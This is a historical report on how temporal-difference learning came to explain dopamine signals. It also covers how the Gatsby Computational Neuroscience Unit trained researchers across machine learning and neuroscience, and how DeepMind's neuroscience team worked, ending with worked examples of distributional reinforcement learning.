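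They add that a learner can also use the same error to judge its own actions, as Barto, Sutton and a colleague had shown with a program in 1983. If an action leads to a better result than expected, the program becomes more likely to choose it again. A brain would therefore need only one broadcast signal to learn both what to expect and what to do.

The 1993 paper appeared in the proceedings of the conference now called NeurIPS, where machine-learning researchers published much of their work. Sejnowski was the founding editor of the journal *Neural Computation* and came to lead the foundation that organises the conference, according to The Transmitter's *Terrence Sejnowski*. His postdocs therefore worked for someone who helped run the journal and conference that would publish research spanning the two fields.

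### Bees before monkeys

The first animal they modelled in detail was the honeybee. Martin Hammer and Randolf Menzel had studied VUMmx1, a neuron that branches widely through the bee's brain, and Hammer had shown that it carries the reward signal when a bee learns an odour. Montague and Dayan saw this neuron as a small version of a diffuse system, with one known cell in place of a whole population.

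They built a small neural network around such a cell and used it to control a simulated bee foraging among flowers. The prediction error trained the network and also determined whether the bee should turn in a random direction. A version of the model appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings in 1993 and another in *Nature* in 1995. The model addressed the known tendency of bumblebees to avoid risk when they forage. In the 1996 paper, the three suggest that a simple learner of this kind may have trouble getting the most reward in the long run, and that this could help to explain why animals sometimes seem averse to risk.

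Kenji Doya and Sejnowski also applied reinforcement learning to birdsong. A young zebra finch listens to an adult male and then practises for months until its song resembles what it heard. In their model, a reward signal rises when the bird's attempt gets closer to the song it remembers. The laboratory was thus testing a general idea about learning in several species. Dopamine in monkeys became the famous case because Schultz had recorded dopamine cells one at a time during learning.

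### What the 1996 paper explained

When the dopamine paper came out in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in March 1996, only Sejnowski was still at Salk. Montague was at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. Dayan had spent two years in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and then moved to MIT.

Montague and colleagues built a model to explain recordings made by Schultz's group. They reprinted that group's figures and included no recordings of their own. In the model, a unit called P represents a small number of dopamine neurons. It receives a signal about reward, and signals from many parts of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) about how the prediction of future reward has just changed. P's output is the sum of these signals, which equals the TD error with γ set to 1.

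In their main simulation, a light came on at time step 41 and a reward followed at step 54. On every fifteenth trial the model received no reward, to imitate the monkey's mistakes. P's output reproduced all three patterns in Schultz's recordings, and its response took about 60 trials to move from the reward to the light.

A harder test compared two tasks, each with an instruction light and a second light that was the monkey's signal to move. In one task the second light always came one second after the first, and the trained monkeys' dopamine neurons didn't respond to it. In the other, the delay varied at random between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, and the neurons did respond. The lights and the juice were the same in both tasks, so a theory that dopamine neurons simply respond to signs of reward would have trouble explaining the difference.

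The model behaved the same way. If the second light always comes on time, the first light fully predicts it, so it causes no prediction error. If its timing varies, the model can't predict exactly when it will appear, so its arrival always causes a small error. The match is impressive, but the tasks also differed in another way. In the variable task, the first light went out before the second came on, so the monkey also had to remember the instruction.

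The theory also changed the interpretation of a negative result. In 1993 Schultz and two colleagues had noticed that dopamine neurons went back to their normal rate between the light and the juice. They concluded that the cells didn't represent the expectation of reward, since cells that did would presumably keep responding while the monkey waited. Montague and colleagues replied that their theory required this return to the normal rate, because the expectation is stored in the connections and the dopamine neurons respond only when it changes.

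### What it predicted

In one untested case, a reward that had always come 50 steps after a cue suddenly came after 25. The model predicted three consequences:

- a burst at the new time of the reward
- a dip at the old time
- a temporary rise in the response to the cue, up to twice its usual size

The rise happens because the model learns about the new reward faster than it unlearns the old one, so for a while the cue predicts both.

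Montague and colleagues had no biological evidence for the way they represented time, and they warned that their second and third predictions depended on it. The warning was justified, since the dip is missing from the later recordings described above. Their basic claim about prediction errors survived because they had kept it separate from the assumption about time, which failed.

They also tried the theory on people. A player chose cards from two decks, A and B, and the payoff from each deck depended on how many of the last 40 cards had come from A. At a certain proportion of A cards, the two decks paid equally well. If the player took more from A than that, B began to pay better, which tempted the player to go back. But the best long-run strategy was to take about 80% of the cards from A. The model always got stuck taking between 30 and 41% of its cards from A. In preliminary experiments,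 most people got stuck near the same point, and a minority found the better strategy.

This support is weaker than it looks. For the card game, the three simplified the error by leaving out the prediction of future reward, which reduces it to the Rescorla–Wagner error. The result may show that people follow immediate payoffs, but it cannot show that they learn from predictions of future reward, which is what distinguishes TD learning from the older theory. The three also acknowledged that many other explanations of such behaviour already existed.

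Their suggestion about addiction was more original. Cocaine prolongs the action of dopamine, which in the model amounts to a falsely large prediction error. Cues associated with the drug, such as a place or a pipe, would come to predict more than any ordinary reward could deliver. If the cues then appeared without the drug, dopamine would fall below its normal level. Some evidence was consistent with this. Other researchers had measured a fall in dopamine after animals stopped receiving morphine, alcohol or cocaine, though the results for amphetamines conflicted.

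The paper gave a very specific answer to the original assignment. It proposed a function for a diffuse system, expressed that function as an equation and identified where experimenters might find the equation wrong. It did not identify where in the brain the predictions are stored.

### Seven rejections

The idea took about four years to get from a conference abstract to a full paper. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013), Montague recalls that journals rejected the study seven times. The number comes from his memory alone, and he doesn't name the journals or say why they rejected it.

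The dates make the story of the rejections believable. Schultz's group published its recordings of monkeys learning the light-and-lever task in January 1992, and the abstract appeared the same year. The *Journal of Neuroscience* received the full paper on 21 August 1995 and accepted it on 6 December, after one revision. That leaves about three years for the rejections. One may have come from the same journal, because Sejnowski and colleagues said at a conference in July, a month before the recorded date of receipt, that the paper had been submitted there.

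Montague remarks in the same article that people now take computational models of the brain more seriously, which suggests one reason for the trouble. But *Nature* published the bee version in 1995, so editors were not opposed to the theory itself. Perhaps they were harder to convince about dopamine, which many specialists still associated with movement. The three also had no experiment of their own and were offering a new explanation of someone else's.

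Dayan and Montague both changed jobs during those years but kept working on the paper. This would have been harder if their new employers had expected them to choose a single field. Montague's support in Houston included money from Baylor's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, and Dayan's department at MIT studied both the brain and cognition. Montague is modest about what they achieved, saying they "tripped and guessed a basically correct setting" for the dopamine data.

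### Meeting the experimenters

Schultz met Sutton, who had developed the algorithm, at a neurobiology meeting in Göttingen in 1995, before the paper came out. Schultz had drawn a diagram that summarised his results. In his autobiography for the Society for Neuroscience, he recalls that Sutton loved the diagram and told him that he was holding some genuine truth in his hands.

Schultz had brought it because he thought Sutton would like to hear about a neural counterpart to TD learning. If he remembers correctly, he was already making the connection himself in 1995. But he gives Dayan much of the credit for explaining why the neurons ignored a predicted reward, and told Gadye that "Peter helped us all see it."

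*Science* then invited Schultz, Dayan and Montague to write a review, which appeared in March 1997. Sejnowski was not an author, and by then none of the three worked at Salk. Schultz reused his diagram in a longer review the next year. He was surprised by how quickly other researchers accepted the data, given how far the idea departed from the usual views of dopamine.

The theorists at Salk therefore began collaborating with Schultz after they had developed the theory. They didn't need to work with him at first because his papers reported the timing of the neurons' responses in enough detail for others to model them. Collaboration became more useful once there were predictions to test.

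Sejnowski kept bringing such people together at summer conferences he held at Woods Hole in the 1990s. At one of them, Schultz heard the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher propose that researchers study reward with the formal tools of economics. Schultz had come across some of these tools as a student in Heidelberg. He began to plan his experiments around them, and they shaped his work for the next 20 years. Glimcher later tested the dopamine theory in a 2005 paper with Hannah Bayer. Montague considered it the first proper quantitative test, and it reassured him that he hadn't been wasting his time.

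A workshop in May 2003 had a similar purpose. It began with an afternoon of public talks at Salk, where Crick chaired and Schultz, Dayan and Glimcher spoke. The group then spent two days at a secluded inn at Rancho Santa Fe, which the organisers chose so that people would talk to one another. Seventeen faculty members, 12 students and postdocs, and an observer from *Science* attended. Montague was there, as were the computer scientist Michael Kearns and the economist Colin Camerer, whose talk was titled "Game theory for neuroscientists (and vice versa)".

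The Swartz Foundation's report on the workshop, *Brains, Rewards and Game Theory* (2003), claims that many of the researchers had never met before and that their discussions led to new collaborations. Several students called it the best meeting they had ever attended. The foundation had reason to praise an event that carried its name, but Schultz's autobiography gives the claim some independent support. From about 2004, he spent roughly two months of most years at Caltech, where he learned economics from Camerer and others. John Allman, who had also attended the workshop, sent the first invitations. Schultz doesn't mention the workshop as the reason, and he may have already known Allman and Camerer.

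### Where the trainees went

Sejnowski calls the 1990s a "golden period" in which he trained a generation of researchers. He is judging his own students, and a laboratory that chooses talented people will produce successful ones whatever it teaches them. Still, working between fields didn't keep them from getting jobs in established departments. Rao, for example, became a computer scientist at the University of Washington.

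Montague spent 17 years in Houston, where he turned to human brain imaging and helped start a unit for computational psychiatry, which uses models of learning and decision making to study mental illness. He then moved to Virginia Tech. Two of his postdocs on these projects, Brooks King-Casas and Pearl Chiu, became professors. Dayan left MIT for University College London in 1998.

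## How did the Gatsby Unit train people in both fields?

Dayan moved to University College London (UCL) to help found the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. At Salk, he and Montague had learned from each other because they happened to share a laboratory. The Gatsby Unit made learning across fields part of a degree. Each year it admitted a few students who were strong in mathematics and taught all of them both machine learning and neuroscience before they started their theses.

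### Ten million pounds and four founders

The unit opened in July 1998 with money from the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, a trust that David Sainsbury had set up. Sainsbury was Britain's science minister when the unit opened. Times Higher Education reported that the foundation would give £10 million over ten years for basic research, and that the unit aimed to win Britain the lead in a field the United States dominated.

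The unit had recruited its four senior scientists by January, according to Hinde's *Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets* (1998). Geoffrey Hinton, the director, and Zoubin Ghahramani came from Toronto, Dayan from MIT, and Zhaoping Li from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Dayan had also spent time at Toronto earlier. The unit could hire him as a teacher because other institutions had already trained him.

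Times Higher Education wrote that the unit would employ 100 scientists, but it turned out much smaller. Spread over ten years, £10 million would have provided only £10,000 a year for each of 100 people, too little to pay their salaries. WB's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* (2005), an entry on a Polish neuroinformatics website, gives the first detailed count, a total of 26 people. By then Dayan had succeeded Hinton as director. A later profile on the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's website, *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*, gives about 35.

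| When | Faculty | Postdocs | Research students | Support staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, press report of the plan | – | – | – | – | 100 scientists |
| By 2005 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 3 | 26 |
| After the move of 2015 | 5 | about 10 | about 15 | 5 | about 35 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | – | about 50 |

The Gatsby Charitable Foundation paid for the unit as a whole. Its *Neuroscience* describes this as core funding, which covers researchers, shared facilities, technical and support staff, and overheads. The foundation had already used this approach at the Sainsbury Laboratory in Norwich, which studies plants and microbes, so it was not specific to neuroscience or computing.

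The foundation also claims that long support lets researchers take bigger risks. Funders tend to praise their own methods, but the claim makes sense for this kind of training. Someone who spends a year learning a second subject may publish very little that year. That year would take up a third of a three-year project grant, so the head of the laboratory would have good reason to discourage it.

### A department of theorists

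The unit aimed to explain the brain's computations with models that were faithful to biology and mathematically sound, according to the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*. It concentrated on theory and relied on other UCL groups for experiments. Hinde reported that the theorists would in turn support those groups and work alongside UCL's Institute of Cognitive Neuroscience.

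Universities usually spread their theorists across departments. A biology department may have one person who builds models, and a computer science department may have one who reads about brains, but neither has many colleagues who can check the details of their work. The Gatsby Unit gathered theorists in one place, which gave each of them an audience of specialists but also put some distance between them and the people who collected the data.

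The unit had no undergraduate or master's programme of its own, and Peter Orbanz, one of its professors, compares it to a single large research group loosely divided into subgroups in *PhD positions at the Gatsby Unit* (Orbanz, 2021). Students eventually chose an adviser, but all the academic staff were supposed to support them, according to a course listing in Prospects' *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*, and the week included research talks, journal clubs and reading groups.

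A doctoral student normally learns the habits of one laboratory, but at the Gatsby Unit a student working on neurons would regularly hear machine-learning researchers present unfinished work and would have to follow it well enough to ask a question. These descriptions come from people who were recruiting students, so they are better evidence of how the unit was meant to work than of what an ordinary week was like.

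A visitor programme brought in researchers from other countries for short and long collaborations. A scientific advisory board oversaw the research, and the foundation reviewed the unit about every five years. That interval suits slow work better than annual reviews would, because a student who arrived just after one review could finish a four-year doctorate before the next. The foundation calls the fourth review, in 2021, successful, but doesn't explain what the reviewers examined or how they judged the training.

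### What students learned in the first year

The doctorate lasted four years. Dayan's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, PhD Programme*, a call for applications for 2016, describes the first year as intensive instruction in both fields. A 2005 syllabus for machine learning and a more recent one for neuroscience show what this involved.

Ghahramani and Maneesh Sahani taught the machine-learning course. Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit's *Unsupervised Learning 2005 Course Web Page* (2005) gives its timetable: two hours every Monday and Thursday from early October to the start of December, with one week off for reading and five assignments. Students needed a good background in statistics, calculus, linear algebra and computer science before they started. Unsupervised learning means finding structure in data without being given the right answers. The course covered these topics in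 order:

- estimating a model from data, and how this relates to compressing the data
- models with hidden causes, and the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm for fitting them
- models of sequences, such as those used in speech recognition
- graphs that represent which quantities depend on which others
- neural networks with hidden units, including Boltzmann machines
- approximate methods for problems too hard to solve exactly
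- choosing between models of different complexity

The EM algorithm is a good example of mathematics that both fields can use. Suppose an electrode picks up impulses from two nearby neurons, and the experimenter wants to know which neuron produced each impulse. Impulses from one neuron tend to be smaller, so the recorded heights form two overlapping bell curves. She could easily sort the impulses if she knew where the curves lay, or find the curves if the impulses were already sorted, but at the start she knows neither.

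The algorithm begins with a guess about the curves. For example, it might start with average heights of 4 and 8 units, a standard deviation of 1 for both curves, and equal firing rates for the two neurons. An impulse with a height of 5.5 then has about an 88% chance of coming from the first neuron and a 12% chance of coming from the second. The algorithm calculates these probabilities for every impulse. It then uses them as weights to recalculate the two averages, so the 5.5-unit impulse counts 0.88 towards the first and 0.12 towards the second. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

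An engineer could use the same procedure to sort documents by subject. Some neuroscientists also think perception resembles it, because the brain has to work out hidden causes, such as objects, from sensory signals. A student who understands the algorithm therefore has a tool for analysing recordings and a possible theory of what the recorded neurons are doing.

The machine-learning teaching changed little for several years. Teh's *Courses* lists a course on probabilistic and unsupervised learning that Yee Whye Teh and Sahani taught every year from 2007 to 2012. A master's student at UCL later took the same course and a second one on approximate inference. Oliveira's *Gatsby Unit PhD Modules Coursework* describes the work, which included deciphering text by random sampling. The courses were open to some people outside the unit, and in 2005 any student or researcher at UCL who knew enough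 mathematics could attend the lectures.

Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *SWC class syllabi* lists 28 topics for the neuroscience course, starting with how to measure activity in neurons and going on to the senses, movement, cognition and internal states such as hunger and sleep. Theorists from the Gatsby Unit teach six of the topics, and most of the other lecturers are experimenters. The two groups' lectures alternate. In the part on the senses, for example, an experimenter introduces sensory systems, Sahani teaches perception as signal processing, an experimenter describes how circuits of cells are organised, and Sahani teaches perception as inference.

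Sahani therefore appears in both syllabuses. Students could learn the mathematics of hidden causes from him in one course and how it applies to the brain in the other. Two subjects are easier to connect when one teacher has already connected them than when separate departments teach them.

Neither syllabus contains much reinforcement learning. The 2005 course mentioned it only in the introduction, to distinguish it from other kinds of learning. In the neuroscience course, it is one of 28 topics, next to one on neuromodulation, which includes the study of dopamine. The syllabuses are years apart and don't cover everything the unit has taught, but they suggest that the first year provided a general mathematical education, and that students who specialised in reward learned most of what they needed from the people already working on it.

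### Who got in, and what they had to become

The unit selected students for mathematical ability and accepted first degrees in many subjects. Dayan's call for applicants lists computer science, engineering, mathematics, neuroscience, physics, psychology and statistics.

The Gatsby Unit fully funded every student it admitted, regardless of nationality, which British doctoral programmes cannot always do. The tax-free stipend was £20,500 a year for students starting in 2016 and, according to Orbanz, £24,000 for 2021. Because the funding did not depend on a supervisor's grant, students could change direction after the first year without losing their income.

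The unit admitted few students each year. If they were spread evenly over a four-year course, it was admitting about three a year in 2005, when it had 12 students, and about four a year later, when it had 15. At that rate it would train 30 to 40 people in a decade.

Neither admission to the Gatsby Unit nor its PhD required full training in both fields. Applicants needed an interest in neuroscience or machine learning, but not necessarily both. According to Sahani's *Gatsby Unit PhD programme (Theoretical Neuroscience and Machine Learning)* (2018), students complete a doctorate in one field, with "minor emphasis" in the other. By the call for 2026 entry, a project could also cover both.

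Everyone who finished the first year should therefore have been able to read papers in both fields and talk to people in either, which is less than dual training. Some students presumably became dual-trained researchers, but the degree did not require it, and the unit's announcements don't include a count of those who did.

### How a theorist joins an experiment

Dayan worked with many kinds of experimenters while he was at the unit. According to the Royal Society, he used models in both the design and the analysis of experiments, including brain imaging. In its calls for students, the unit listed UCL's functional imaging researchers among its neighbours.

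Researchers can rarely put electrodes into a healthy person's brain, so they use imaging to study prediction errors in people. A scanner measures blood oxygen, which changes with the activity of large numbers of neurons. To look for prediction errors in these measurements, researchers need a model that gives a value for the error on each trial.

If volunteers in a scanner see a light followed by a drop of juice, the theorist can run the TD formula on the sequence each volunteer received. With the learning rate used earlier, the predicted errors at the time of the juice are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 on the first three trials. The experimenters can then search for parts of the brain where the signal changes in the same way.

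With only those trials, the result would be hard to interpret. A region that habituated to the juice, responding less with each repetition, would also show a signal that shrank from one trial to the next. The theorist can point this out before scanning starts and suggest leaving out the juice on some later trials, where TD learning predicts an error close to −1 and habituation makes no specific prediction. If the theorist sees the data only afterwards, it is too late to add trials without juice.

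Brain imaging can show that activity in a region follows the predicted errors, but even with better mathematics it can't show that dopamine neurons caused that activity. The scanner measures blood oxygen, which changes over several seconds, while a dopamine burst lasts a fraction of a second, and many things besides dopamine affect the signal. Imaging therefore supplements recordings from single cells in animals but does not replace them.

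### A building shared with experimenters

For about its first 17 years, the unit worked near experimenters in Queen Square, in central London. Its funders came to think that being nearby was not enough, and in 2007 the foundation's trustees decided to expand their support for neuroscience specifically to link the unit with experiments. To do this, the foundation and Wellcome, a large British medical charity, built the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre for Neural Circuits and Behaviour at UCL.

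The unit moved into the new building in 2015, and the centre's experimental work began there the following spring. The theorists work in a central area connected to the laboratories, near shared discussion areas. They also became a minority. Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Research Fellow in Neuroscience* (2019), an advertisement for a joint post, gives the centre's expected size as about 14 experimental groups and around 150 scientists, compared with about 35 people in the unit.

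Sharing a building made joint teaching easier. First-year students from the Gatsby Unit and the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre now take the neuroscience lectures together, and the centre's *Why study at SWC?* describes a day-long symposium that they organise each year. The rest of their training still differs. Gatsby students take machine-learning courses, while the centre's students start with a three-week course in which they build a robot and later in the year build a two-photon microscope, an instrument for imaging living tissue.

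The joint post advertised in 2019 was for a researcher who had finished, or nearly finished, a doctorate. It came with a mentor from the unit and another from the centre, as well as laboratory space, computing and money for research costs. The funding lasted three years, with two more if a review went well. Applicants first submitted an anonymous half-page outline. Those who passed developed a full proposal with their intended mentors, and an external committee reviewed it.

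A theorist who wants to run an experiment usually has to persuade the head of a laboratory to spend money and space on someone else's idea. This arrangement made that easier because the fellow arrived with funding and both mentors had agreed to the project before it started. However, applicants already needed a strong background in both experimental methods and theory, so the post was better suited to developing people who knew both fields than to teaching newcomers a second one.

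Lin's *GCNU-SWC Joint PhD Programme 2025* later announced a joint doctorate with a deadline in November 2024, 17 years after the trustees' decision and about nine years after the move. Students take first-year courses in systems neuroscience (the study of how circuits of neurons work together), theoretical neuroscience and machine learning, and then belong to both groups of trainees. In the following year's call, Lin's *GCNU-SWC Joint PhD Programme* (2025), the stated aim is still to "bridge the gap between theory and experiments".

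The two centres thought this necessary, which suggests that sharing a building had left a gap between theory and experiment. That gap is separate from the one between machine learning and neuroscience, which the unit had taught students to cross since its early years. The joint programme asks for a keen interest in neuroscience, whereas the unit's own doctorate also accepts people who are interested only in machine learning. A graduate of the joint programme may be very good at combining theory with experiment without ever publishing in machine learning.

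### Where they went afterwards

The Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit reports in its *Call for applications* for 2026 entry that over 40% of its former doctoral students and postdocs hold faculty positions. Another 30% or so work in research and development at companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Two alumni were among DeepMind's founders, and one of them, Demis Hassabis, spoke at the unit's 21st birthday event in 2019.

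Four years earlier, Orbanz had put the share of alumni in academia at about two thirds. The two figures measure different things, since a postdoc or fellow is in academia without holding a faculty position. Both could therefore be right even if nothing had changed. Prospects gives a third figure, that about 90% have secured academic or industry positions, but this is even less informative because it covers nearly every job such a person would want.

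Over 40% in faculty positions is still high for any doctoral programme, since many more people have doctorates than professorships. It's harder to say how much of this the unit caused. The unit chose a handful of people with unusual mathematical ability, paid them well and put them in London among well-known scientists. Many would probably have done well elsewhere. To separate the effect of training from that of selection, the unit would need to compare its students with a group such as applicants who narrowly missed a place, and its announcements include no such comparison.

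The figures also don't distinguish people who work in both fields from those who work in only one. An alumnus who studies the statistics of large data sets and another who studies reward in the brain both count as faculty. The percentages are therefore weak evidence that learning two subjects produced many researchers who work in both, though they are good evidence that it didn't ruin anyone's career prospects.

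### Did anyone copy it?

The foundation says that various institutions have duplicated the Gatsby model, but it doesn't name them. Some of its grant recipients may be among them. David Sainsbury's *Neuroscience*, a page written while Dayan was director, lists the Gatsby Initiative in Brain Circuitry at Columbia University and the Interdisciplinary Centre for Neural Computation at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Theorists were prominent in both, including Larry Abbott at Columbia and Haim Sompolinsky in Jerusalem.

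Sainsbury does not describe either group as a copy of the unit, and funding alone would not make them copies. A copy would need most of the unit's features, such as a small department of theorists from both fields, a shared first year, student funding that doesn't depend on a supervisor, and support for a decade at a time. People who left the unit may also have spread its ideas. Dayan, a former director of the unit, became a director of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Germany, where he could set up research on his own terms. But his appointment is weak evidence that the institute adopted the unit's model.

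Long-term funding is probably the hardest part to reproduce. The unit has relied on one donor for its core support since 1998, which means a small group of trustees has had to keep believing in it. They have funded it for far longer than the ten years they first promised. They also have enough influence to change its research, and in 2007 they decided that the work should be more closely tied to experiments. The researchers seem to have gained from that decision, but the trustees could equally have made a bad one.

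### Has the unit drifted towards machine learning?

Machine learning has grown enormously since 1998, and its funding and students might be expected to draw the Gatsby Unit toward that field. After the 2021 review, the foundation said the unit was strengthening its theoretical bases in machine learning. Counting the faculty who work mainly in machine learning is a simple way to test whether the unit has shifted.

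| Period | Mainly machine learning | Neuroscience or both |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Hinton, Ghahramani | Dayan, Li |
| About 2011 | Teh, Gretton | Dayan, Latham, Sahani |
| Current list | Gretton, Orbanz | Sahani, Latham, Palmigiano, Saxe |

Each list has two people in the machine-learning column, while the total rises from four to five to six. The sorting is rough. Hinton is hard to place because he built neural networks partly to understand the brain, and job titles don't show what people have published lately. Still, there is no evidence in the lists that machine learning has pushed neuroscience out. The newer members include Andrew Saxe, who holds a joint post with the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre and develops mathematics to describe learning in the brain, and Agostina Palmigiano, who studies computation in the cortex.

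Sahani had taken over as director by October 2018, and the current list of research groups no longer includes Dayan. None of the six group descriptions mentions dopamine or reinforcement learning by name, though Palmigiano's interests include how signals about choice and reward affect the cortex. The unit's calls for students still list reinforcement learning in brains and machines among its subjects.

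As of 2026, the Gatsby Unit still has around 50 people and its own four-year doctorate. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre has closed applications to its doctorate for September 2027, according to its *PhD Applications for September 2027 Are Now Closed*, and applicants could ask in the same application to be considered for the joint programme. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who is not on the unit's faculty list, is the lecturer for both reinforcement learning and neuromodulation in the shared first-year course.

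## How did DeepMind's neuroscience team work, and what became of it?

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met as postdoctoral researchers at the Gatsby Unit. Hassabis had just finished a doctorate on memory at UCL, and in 2009 and 2010 he worked on a Wellcome fellowship at the unit, MIT and Harvard, according to Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis*. Legg had come from Switzerland, where he wrote a doctoral thesis on how to define and measure the intelligence of any possible machine. In 2010 they founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman.

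Neither was working on dopamine, and the unit had no plan to produce a company. But few other departments would have had a place for both a student of human memory and a theorist of machine intelligence. Their company aimed to build artificial general intelligence and treated neuroscience as one of several promising routes to it.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $650 million, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). The neuroscience team did its best-known work after the sale, so a large technology company paid for that work.

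### A sabbatical that didn't end

Matthew Botvinick, who led the team for a long time, came to neural networks through medicine. During a psychiatry rotation at Cornell, his adviser gave him *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work on neural networks as models of the mind. He stayed up all night reading it, according to *Thinking Outside the Brain* (Hartle, 2019). He then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon while completing his psychiatry residency, and became a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and later at Princeton.

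In 2015 Botvinick took a sabbatical from Princeton to find out what DeepMind was doing and to catch up on machine learning. "I never left," he told Hartle. Stanford HAI's *Matthew Botvinick* dates his formal move to 2016 and also lists him as an honorary professor at the Gatsby Unit. The sabbatical presumably made the decision easier for both sides, because Botvinick could see the work before he gave up a professorship and DeepMind could see whether a neuroscientist was useful to its engineers.

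By October 2019 he had a team of 50, about the size of the whole Gatsby Unit today. Among its members was Jane Wang, who earned a doctorate in applied physics at the University of Michigan and then did research in cognitive neuroscience at Northwestern University, according to CogX's *Jane Wang*. Another, Kim Stachenfeld, studied chemical engineering before she turned to mathematical models of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. She had begun that work with Botvinick as a graduate student.

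The most detailed account of how the team worked is Kim Stachenfeld's interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 193 Kim Stachenfeld* (2024). She says Botvinick described the team's members as "bilingual". They worked on both machine-learning problems and neuroscience, and published at NeurIPS. This is close to how this report uses "dual-trained", although it is the members' own description of their team.

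DeepMind evidently hired people already trained in at least one field, but they could learn more on the job. Stachenfeld's early models used linear algebra she could work out exactly. At DeepMind she noticed that far more of her colleagues used neural networks. She joined a group that trained such networks to predict how physical systems move, because her work on the hippocampus was also about predicting what comes next.

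### The case for studying brains at an AI company

In 2017 Hassabis, Botvinick, Dharshan Kumaran and Christopher Summerfield published a review in the journal *Neuron* that urged AI researchers to pay more attention to neuroscience. All four worked at DeepMind, and between them they also held posts at the Gatsby Unit, elsewhere at UCL and at Oxford. Stachenfeld later took a similar post at Columbia University, where she officially spends one day a week advising students and postdocs. Such posts kept DeepMind's researchers in touch with experimenters and their data.

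*AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017), a summary of the review for DeepMind's website, gives two reasons for AI researchers to study brains. The first is that brains can suggest new algorithms. For example, DeepMind built a program that reviews stored experience much as a resting rat's brain replays its runs through a maze. The second is that neuroscience can validate existing algorithms, because finding one in the brain suggests that engineers are on the right track.

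The argument about validation is the weaker of the two. Evolution shaped brains under constraints that computers don't share, such as slow cells and a small supply of energy, so a method that suits a brain may be a poor choice for a computer. Engineers can also test an algorithm by running it, which is usually cheaper than recording from neurons. A match with the brain is perhaps most useful for deciding which methods deserve further work when they can't yet solve the problems they are meant for.

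The problems Hassabis and his colleagues had in mind included learning from few examples, understanding the physical world and imagining future events. They conceded that AI researchers had not yet used much of what neuroscientists were learning about how people plan.

According to Stachenfeld, the team chose only projects that could teach neuroscientists something and were also relevant to an open problem in machine learning. One such problem was continual learning, in which a system has to learn new things without forgetting old ones. Another was credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier steps contributed to a result.

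The rule was not strict. The physics group used graph neural networks, which represent a system as objects and the relations between them, such as particles that collide. Stachenfeld calls the group's work a pure machine-learning project with only a tenuous connection to neuroscience. DeepMind apparently expected neuroscientists to be useful partly because of how they thought about problems, even in work unrelated to brains.

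### What the company offered

Stachenfeld now works at both Columbia and DeepMind. At Columbia she studies more conceptual questions with smaller models, while at DeepMind she can study similar ideas at a much larger scale. For example, a university group might use a toy model to study what memory adds to learning, whereas at DeepMind she can examine a large language model that looks things up in Wikipedia. Academics can do this too, but it is harder for them because DeepMind already has the computers and software.

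The team could also publish its work, and its papers appeared in *Nature*, *Neuron* and *Nature Neuroscience* as well as at machine-learning conferences. Stachenfeld says that contributing important scientific results has always been part of how DeepMind presents itself, so publishing also served the company's interests.

Writing for both neuroscience and machine learning took some adjustment, because the two fields reward different kinds of exaggeration. Stachenfeld thinks neuroscientists are tempted to overstate how many results a model explains, and machine-learning researchers to overstate how new a method is. She says a machine-learning paper rarely explains how its model relates to others, and that the only real way to find out is to have a beer with whoever built it. Many of those people were colleagues at DeepMind.

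### Learning the whole spread of rewards

The team's best-known result began with video games. DeepMind had built the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that combined a neural network with Q-learning, the algorithm whose convergence Dayan had helped to prove. For each action, DQN estimated the average total reward to expect. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos, also at DeepMind, changed the program to estimate the probability of each of a range of totals. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, the new version performed well on Atari games.

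It isn't obvious why this should help, since the program still picks the action with the highest average. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* suggests the network learns a better internal representation of the game. Suppose one position always leads to a reward of 5, while another leads to 0 or 10 with equal odds. A network that predicts only averages can treat the two positions as the same. To predict the spread, it has to distinguish them, and the features it learns in doing so may be useful elsewhere in the game.

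A list of probabilities would be hard to look for in a brain. But there is another version of distributional reinforcement learning that uses many separate units, each of which makes its own prediction and corrects it with the TD rule. Each unit i has one learning rate for positive errors and another for negative errors:

if δᵢ is positive: change in Vᵢ = αᵢ⁺ × δᵢ

if δᵢ is negative: change in Vᵢ = αᵢ⁻ × δᵢ

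Suppose a light always precedes a reward of either 0 or 10, with equal odds, and the trial then ends. The error is the reward minus the unit's prediction. If a unit's rates are in the ratio 3:1, its prediction changes three times as much for a positive error as for a negative error of the same size. The prediction stops drifting at 7.5, where the upward and downward changes balance on average. There, a reward of 10 produces an error of 2.5, which is multiplied by three to give 7.5, and a reward of 0 produces an error of −7.5.

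For these rewards, the general formula is:

Vᵢ = 10 × αᵢ⁺ / (αᵢ⁺ + αᵢ⁻)

A unit with equal rates therefore settles at 5, the average, and a unit with rates of 1:3 settles at 2.5. Each prediction still moves a little after every reward, but it stays close to its settling point if the learning rates are small. Statisticians call these values expectiles.

| Ratio of positive to negative rate | Reward always 5 | Reward 0 or 10, equal odds | Reward 10 on nine trials in ten, otherwise 0 |
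|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 5 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| 1:1 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 1:3 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

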